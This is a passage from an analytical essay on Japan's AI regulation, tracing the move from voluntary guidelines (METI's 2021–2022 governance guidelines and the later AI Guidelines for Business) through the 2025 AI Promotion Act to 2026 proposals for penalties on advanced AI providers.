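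The group's advice to wait was defensible in 2021 because the technology was changing, the European proposal was new, and a mistaken law would have been hard to undo. But its finding that Japan didn't need a law was poorly supported. Companies can describe well how regulation burdens them, but they have less reason to look for harm to other people. The group did not estimate how often AI was harming people in Japan or compare the harm a law might prevent with the innovation it might discourage, and a handbook for consumers does not provide that analysis.

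### The weaknesses the group admitted

The expert group acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to follow its proposed guideline because it was voluntary. It suggested publicising the guideline's business value, or giving companies that respect AI principles extra points when they bid for government AI contracts. MIC's secretariat had suggested a similar use of procurement in 2016, but it was still only a proposal in 2021.

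Monitoring would be loose. The group thought the government might survey companies about whether they used the guideline and, if few did, find out why. Such a survey could count the companies that say they follow the guideline, but it would reveal little about whether their AI was safe or fair.

Victims might also go without compensation. The expert group repeated the study group's concerns about negligence and the Product Liability Act, and its warning that victims get nothing if the provider has no money. It did not decide whether to fix this for AI as a whole or sector by sector. It also admitted that Japan had made little progress on rules for the government's own use of AI.

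### Why Japan prefers soft law

Outside observers attribute the preference for guidelines partly to habit. Inoue and Kamata, two Japanese practitioners, describe an administrative tradition that often favours "regulation by guidance" over punishment in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (2025). In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Yoshinaga argues that companies tend to follow official guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. The government also invites leading firms onto the committees that write the guidelines, which makes it awkward for those firms to ignore them.

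Yoshinaga adds that many technology companies were already following the three guidelines that preceded the 2024 *AI Guidelines for Business*, but gives no figures. The expert group was evidently less confident, because it listed the lack of incentives first among its unsolved problems. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), from the American think tank CSIS, also finds the Japanese approach workable, but notes that guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors ignore them.

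CSIS also offers a cultural explanation. It argues that there is little demand for precautionary laws because Japanese people worry less than Westerners that AI will one day match human abilities across the board and threaten humanity. This may explain the lack of interest in that particular danger, but the public still worries about AI more generally. The Cabinet Office's page on the AI Act cites many citizens' anxiety about AI risks as part of the background to the 2025 law.

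A more practical explanation is that existing laws already applied to AI. Mitsuhiro Gujima of the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) lists the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, the Copyright Act and the laws against misleading consumers as the statutes that companies most often encounter. A shop that publishes a false product description written by AI can be liable just as if an employee had written it.

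However, existing law protects people only as far as regulators use it. The privacy regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023, but Inoue and Kamata found that by July 2025 it had issued no further public warnings and taken no specific enforcement action against AI developers. Parliament can also loosen these laws, as it did in July 2026 when it eased the limits on using personal data to develop AI while strengthening safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026).

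Two lawyers at the firm Baker McKenzie consider "soft law" a fair general description of Japan's approach, but warn businesses not to take the label at face value. They point to the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts. A farmer who buys smart equipment with a government subsidy must have a service contract that complies with these guidelines, so a supplier who rejects them loses the sale, even though they are not a statute. The lawyers mention the term "semi-hard law" for such rules. Courts may also consult the *AI Guidelines for Business* when they interpret the law, according to Inoue and Kamata, and investors may use them to assess companies.

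The farming example shows how a ministry can give a guideline force, but not that METI's guideline had any. A closer example of this came in May 2025, when Japan's Digital Agency told ministries to apply the common principles of the *AI Guidelines for Business* when buying generative AI, as Yoshinaga describes. Such pressure also has drawbacks. The companies that spoke to the expert group had feared that a voluntary guideline would become compulsory in practice, and a rule imposed through contracts gets less democratic scrutiny than a statute.

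### The 2024 proposal for binding rules

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew more attention to the risks of general-purpose AI, and the EU, the United States and China began to adopt or prepare binding rules. In February 2024 a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed an AI law for Japan. The slides by Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, *Draft Proposal on Legal Governance for Responsible AI* (2024), concern foundation models, large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, had served on the 2021 expert group.

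Under the draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain size or with certain purposes. Each would have seven duties:

- test the AI for safety in especially risky areas, using its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft
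- help third parties find and report weaknesses
- tell users when content is AI-generated
- publish the AI's capabilities and limits
- support research on risks to society

Companies or their associations would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government or a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute. The government could demand information, inspect premises and impose penalties, though the drafters did not specify the amounts.

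They justified the law with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the international agreements on AI offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows too little about it to assess the danger. In the other, an American company's model causes an accident, and the company responds first to Western regulators who have legal powers over it, while Japan waits for information and the damage spreads.

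CSIS interprets the proposal mainly as an attempt to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws. That may have been part of the motive, but the second scenario also describes a practical disadvantage for Japan. This disadvantage is also a weakness in the 2021 argument, because reputation and good relations with ministries have less influence on a developer that does little business in Japan.

The draft put general duties in law and left the details to industry, which was closer to METI's original theory than the expert group's report had been. By April the party was more cautious. The LDP project team's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) based policy on voluntary action and called for only the minimum necessary hard law.

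### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

A government study group began studying the question in July 2024. That winter it consulted the public on its draft findings and received 4,557 comments, 93% of them from individuals, according to the AI Strategy Council secretariat's summary of the consultation (2025). Individuals featured much more prominently than in the 2021 evidence, although people who respond to consultations are not a representative sample. The council's summary of its interim report (2025) recommended combining statutes and guidelines, with government inquiries and advice for companies.

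The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act covers AI in general, but it is not the kind of law the expert group had opposed. Gujima explains that businesses are expected to use AI and cooperate with government measures. The government issues guidelines under Article 13, and under Article 16 it investigates cases where AI has harmed people's rights or interests and advises the companies involved. The Act carries no penalties. Policymakers had discussed publicly naming uncooperative companies but created no formal procedure for it.

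### Penalties return in late 2026

The Act soon proved weak. A Cabinet Office working group reported in November 2026 that some businesses, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16. The group's outline for amending the Act, described by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *Draft Outline for the AI Act Review* (2026), would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The group is concerned about AI that could assist cyberattacks or terrorism with weapons such as biological agents, or that behaves unexpectedly and causes major disruption. The requirements would also cover foreign services with enough users in Japan.

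On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to Japan's AI law, and the government intends to submit it to the Diet (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The penalties would apply only to those who defy a government order or a demand for information. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the proposed maximum at a fine of 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals.

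Industry testimony had also changed. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. Google still warned against rigid regulation and opposed duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic firms would carry the burden if the rules did not cover foreign ones.

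The working group maintained that a single law on all AI risks would be inappropriate, and most uses of AI would stay under guidelines and existing laws. The planned duties still depart from the expert group's 2021 advice against binding horizontal rules. The expert group had counted rules as horizontal if they covered a class of AI defined by anything other than a specific use, and the bill would define the AI it covers largely by capability.

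## The economy ministry's AI guidelines for companies (2021 and 2022)

The expert group wanted a voluntary guideline for companies instead of a general AI law. METI released version 1.0 of its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* on 9 July 2021, the same day as the group's report, and version 1.1 on 28 January 2022, after a public consultation. METI official Takuya Izumi was the lead author, and a working group of six, chaired by Naoto Ikegai, discussed the drafts. The guidelines follow the steps of the agile governance cycle, so a company can see what to do first and what comes next.

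### Who should follow the guidelines

The guidelines are not legally binding. METI hoped companies would refer to them when doing business with one another and so develop a common understanding of good practice. It also warned that a company could follow the guidelines and still break the law.

The guidelines cover systems built with machine learning, including machines that contain such software. METI also expected companies to consult them where necessary for other software that can replace human judgment in ways users can't easily see. Some commenters objected that this might extend the guidelines to almost any technology. METI answered in its published replies to the consultation (2022) that it only meant the guidelines might be useful in such cases.

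The guidelines address three kinds of company:

- developers, which build or retrain AI systems as a business
- operators, which run a system for themselves or others and have some responsibility for its operation or performance
- data providers, which supply data for training and similar purposes

One company can have several of these roles. Users, who are not responsible for running or maintaining the system, have no action targets (METI's term for the general steps it asks companies to take).

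One commenter asked METI to explain the roles using examples such as hiring interviews and facial recognition, but METI used translation software. The company that builds the software is a developer, the company that provides it to clients is an operator, and a company that buys it for internal use is a user. By the same reasoning, an employer that buys software to score job interviews might be only a user, with nothing to do under the guidelines, although its use of the software affects every applicant. MIC's 2019 guidelines, by contrast, had covered business users.

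### From risk analysis to goals

The guidelines set 21 action targets, seven of which are more detailed versions of others. METI considered the targets suitable for every AI company whose systems could have a certain level of negative impact on society. It illustrated them with examples of hypothetical companies describing their own practices, and real companies can copy, adapt or ignore these examples.

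Target 1-1 is to understand the benefits and harms an AI system may bring, including unintended ones, and to keep top management informed. In one hypothetical example, a company looks for past incidents involving similar systems and, if it finds none, for warnings that such incidents could happen. METI pointed readers to a public database of more than 1,000 incident reports, but noted that companies may treat their own near misses as valuable private knowledge.

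Target 1-2 concerns social acceptance. Before fully launching a system, the company should find out what people affected by it think, and ask again later. One hypothetical company sorts uses of AI into four groups, ranging from uses society would probably reject no matter how well the company explained them, to uses unlikely to harm consumers.

For target 1-3, the company assesses its "AI proficiency", meaning how ready it is to develop and operate AI. It considers its experience, its engineers, and what its staff know about the technology and its ethics. METI described an operator that skipped this step because another firm built its systems. Complaints rose, and the operator found it had not known enough to communicate properly with the developer.

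After this analysis, a company might decide not to use AI, to limit it to low-risk purposes, or to use it and manage the risks. Target 2-1 is then to consider setting AI governance goals, such as a company AI policy. A company can adopt the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI as its goals if it thinks they are sufficient.

### Gap analysis

Target 3-1 asks companies to make gap analysis an essential part of managing AI. METI described a process with four steps:

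1. Compare the AI system with the company's goals and identify any gap.
2. Work out the effects of the gap.
3. If there are harmful effects, judge whether they are acceptable, considering their severity, scope and frequency.
4. If they are not acceptable, reconsider how to develop or operate the system.

The company should build this process into suitable stages, such as design, development, pre-launch and use. Top management leads, and operational staff work out the details. People not directly involved in developing or operating the system should also take part.

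In METI's example of a small company, the chief technology officer draws up a checklist based on the Social Principles. Developers report the gaps, and staff from outside development join the meeting that reviews them. In its example of a larger company, every project goes to an AI ethics committee whose members do not work on that project. The committee can advise a project team to reconsider, and its head can take remaining concerns to the executive responsible, but METI did not describe any power for the committee to veto a project.

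METI also stated that it "would not be appropriate to stop the development or provision of AI" merely because of a gap. This is sensible, since few systems fully meet every goal, and a company that had to stop each time would have a reason not to look for gaps. However, METI did not specify when a company should stop, so the company decides what to do even if redesign cannot make a serious harm acceptable.

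Three more detailed targets support the process. Companies should adopt their industry's standard gap analysis if one exists (3-1-1). Operators should tell users about likely gaps and how they are handling them, and provide an easy way to get in touch (3-1-2). Data providers should explain where their data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and any limits on its use, and developers should choose providers that do so (3-1-3).

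### The contract developer's case

One of METI's hypothetical companies develops AI systems for client firms to operate. Its contracts make the client responsible for accidents unless the developer caused them. Near the end of one project, the developer noticed risks in how the client would operate the system. It told the client that the system needed redesigning, and had to pay part of the cost.

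METI did not specify what the system did, so the details and figures here are invented. Suppose a pharmacy chain orders a system that takes repeat prescriptions by telephone. The developer trains it on recordings of people under 60. Just before delivery, the developer learns that 300 of the chain's 1,000 daily callers are over 75. The system mishears 5% of these callers and 1% of the others, which means 15 + 7 = 22 wrong orders a day. If it were as accurate for older callers as for younger ones, there would be 10. The developer now needs new recordings, more training and another round of tests, and the two companies argue about who should pay.

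An early gap analysis would start with the likely users. Appendix 2 of the guidelines contains sample questions for this, including whether the developer and operator understand that users may include children, elderly people or other vulnerable groups. The developer would ask the pharmacy chain about this at the planning stage and learn the callers' ages. It could then test a prototype on a few hundred recordings of older people and compare the result with a goal such as fairness. The gap would be clear, and the harm could be severe because the wrong medicine can injure someone. The companies could agree to collect suitable recordings and have a pharmacist confirm each order, and include both costs in the original price.

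Later questions in the appendix follow up on the same issue, covering whether the developer has made the interface and warnings easier to understand, and whether the operator understands the system's limits and has explained them to users.

After its expensive project, METI's hypothetical developer created a standard gap analysis, shared it with its clients and began using it early in its projects, which made negotiations easier. This is a persuasive business reason to follow the guidelines, but only if the developer has to pay for late changes. A company gains less from finding a risk early if the harm falls on people who can't easily complain or claim compensation. The early analysis would also fail if the pharmacy chain didn't know its callers' ages.

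### Cooperation, records and review

The rest of the system design stage concerns staff and other companies. Target 3-2 is to improve AI literacy. In METI's examples, a small company uses outside courses, and a large one requires all employees to take an online AI ethics course of about an hour. Target 3-3 is to share the information needed to solve problems that one company cannot handle alone, while protecting trade secrets. Companies should also track how information passes between them (3-3-1) and regularly collect news of rules, good practice and incidents (3-3-2).

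Target 3-4 is to spare users trouble by preventing incidents and responding early. Companies working on the same system should divide the work of dealing with its uncertainties so as to minimise the total harm (3-4-1). This will often mean giving part of the work to the operator, and METI explained that responsibility should go to whoever can realistically reduce the harm. Companies should also consider preparing and rehearsing a response to incidents (3-4-2).

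Once the management system is running, the company should keep records of its gap analysis so that it can explain its work to outsiders (4-1). It should also monitor each AI system in trials and in full use (4-2). Developers should help operators with the monitoring, though METI did not expect developers to do it themselves or pay for it. The company should consider publishing information about its AI governance alongside other non-financial information, such as its business strategy (4-3).

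People independent of the management system should check whether it works (5-1). The small company in METI's example has no audit department, so colleagues do the checking. Because they may be too lenient with one another, they report to an auditor who answers to the AI governance officer. Companies should also consider asking outsiders for their opinions (5-2).

Finally, target 6-1 is to repeat the analysis in targets 1-1 to 1-3 "in a timely manner", though METI set no interval. The new analysis may lead the company to change its goals. One of METI's hypothetical companies reports to management regularly but tries to avoid "governance fatigue" from haphazard reviews.

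### Steps a company can decline

METI allowed companies to decline four of these steps if they could explain why.

| Step | When a company may decline | Who may ask for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing its AI proficiency (1-3) | It judges the possible harm to be minor | Stakeholders |
| Setting AI governance goals (2-1) | It judges the possible harm to be minor | Stakeholders |
| Disclosing its AI governance (4-3) | It has considered doing so and decided against it | People outside the company |
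| Seeking outside views (5-2) | It has considered doing so and decided against it | People outside the company |

A company without goals should still understand the Social Principles and carry out the later targets as needed.

When a commenter asked how much explanation the first exemption required, METI replied that the company should be able to give its reason if a stakeholder asks. The company does not have to publish anything, so a person affected by the system would need to know that it uses AI and suspect that it has skipped a step before asking. METI also declined to give examples of minor harm, because companies know their own circumstances better. This leaves each company to judge the harm and decide whether to exempt itself.

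The first two exemptions are reasonable for a small firm with a harmless product. The others are more doubtful because they apply even when the possible harm is serious. They resemble the "comply or explain" rule in the Corporate Governance Code, which had produced little explanation. In one of METI's own examples, a developer sees no need to consult consumers or ethics experts because its clients use its systems only in their own operations. It concludes that discrimination is not directly relevant, but such a system can still discriminate against employees.

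### What changed in version 1.1

The consultation ran from 9 July to 15 September 2021 and brought 12 submissions from Japan and abroad. METI divided them into 60 points and answered each. The main changes were modest:

- METI limited the definitions of developer and operator to those acting "as a business". Commenters had wanted more detailed categories that recognised researchers and open-source programmers.
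- It made clear that a company's goals can include increasing AI's benefits.
- It added the principle of fair competition to target 3-3, because companies that share information might use it to restrict competition.
- It added non-governmental organisations and trade unions to the outsiders whose views companies should consider seeking.
- It added a short passage on explainability, based on a draft by the American standards institute NIST.
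- It deleted a diagram that seemed to suggest that companies with more AI proficiency were more likely to depart from AI principles.

METI rejected most requests for firmer rules. One commenter wanted the guidelines to say they were not legally binding "at present", and called for outside monitoring and certification. METI kept the original wording. Another asked what damage would count as an incident. METI replied that the guidelines were not binding and were meant only to make companies think about such possibilities.

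Some companies would have welcomed more precision. According to the expert group's minutes, compiled for METI by Mizuho Research & Technologies (2022), the group discussed bias in hiring software with DataRobot Japan in November 2021. DataRobot noted that most people with doctorates in Japan are men, which makes a doctorate the kind of indirect clue to sex that MIC's panel had warned about. Its approach was to record only that the person had a university degree, which made the software somewhat less accurate. The minutes also record a suggestion that guidelines could reassure suppliers of hiring software by sorting biases into about three levels, from those firms must remove to those left to their judgment, but Version 1.1 does not include such a scale.

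The first commenter on METI's list asked what a company would gain by following the guidelines, and feared that nobody would consult them if there were no benefit. JEITA (2021) supported the text but asked METI to consider incentives, along with help for small firms and start-ups. METI promised to keep studying incentives.

### Evidence of use

No published study seems to have examined whether the guidelines changed how companies develop or operate AI. METI created no register or certificate for companies that follow them, so counting those companies would be difficult. In July 2021, members of the expert group asked for a common way to show that a company was following the guidelines.

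The best evidence comes from companies that described their practices to the group: Panasonic in July 2021, the online marketplace operator Mercari in January 2022, and Fujitsu in March 2022. The minutes give the most detail on Fujitsu. Its AI ethics office reported directly to the president, who also attended meetings of a committee of outside experts. The company kept this committee separate from the board, partly to avoid company-law restrictions unrelated to AI ethics. An internal service advised on ethical questions, including how Fujitsu's business customers would provide its technology to the public.

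These arrangements closely resemble METI's examples, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the guidelines caused them. Fujitsu said it had been trying out such measures for more than three years, and it published its AI principles in March 2019. Sony and NEC also had AI principles by 2019. METI interviewed all five companies while preparing the guidelines, so the guidelines may reflect what they were already doing. Fujitsu did recommend the guidelines to companies with fewer resources as a way to start with whatever they could manage.

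The guidelines may also have had some commercial use. One commenter complained that an audit firm had begun selling assessments of AI proficiency while the consultation was still open. METI replied only that it was working to make the guidelines better understood.

The government's later surveys concern the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which replaced METI's text. In February 2025, ten months after their publication, MIC's summary of a survey and interviews reported that 79% of respondents had heard of them. The figure is encouraging, but awareness is easier to achieve than a change in conduct. MIC's samples may also have favoured well-informed companies, because it recruited through associations whose members probably know more about AI guidelines than most companies do. It used three industry associations for a survey in October 2024, which aimed for about 50 replies, and five associations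 for another in autumn 2025, including one devoted to AI governance.

### The merger and later revisions

Public interest had grown by early 2024. A one-month consultation on the merged draft drew 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals, according to the ministries' summary of responses. Publishers, broadcasters and artists' groups responded alongside technology companies.

The *AI Guidelines for Business* merged METI's guidelines with MIC's in April 2024. They address developers, providers and business users, so an employer that buys interview-scoring software now has responsibilities under them. Data providers no longer have their own category.

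The merged guidelines kept all six steps of the agile cycle. An appendix also kept METI's main action targets in sequence, from 1-1 to 6-1, with practical examples. These targets include gap analysis and the assessment of AI proficiency. Much of the advice on how a company should organise its work therefore came from METI, while much of the content of the shared principles overlaps with MIC's guidelines and the Social Principles.

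METI had called its guidelines a "living document" and expected to revise them through the same cycle it recommended to companies. The ministries have kept revising the merged text, releasing a minor update in November 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Some changes were small. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) notes that the preface to version 1.1 gained a reference to the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that Japan had chaired. According to MIC's slides from March 2026, a MIC panel on AI governance does most of the ministry's detailed work on updates, and the Conference toward AI Network Society, which wrote the 2017 and 2019 guidelines, approves them. METI runs a parallel panel with Japan's AI Safety Institute.
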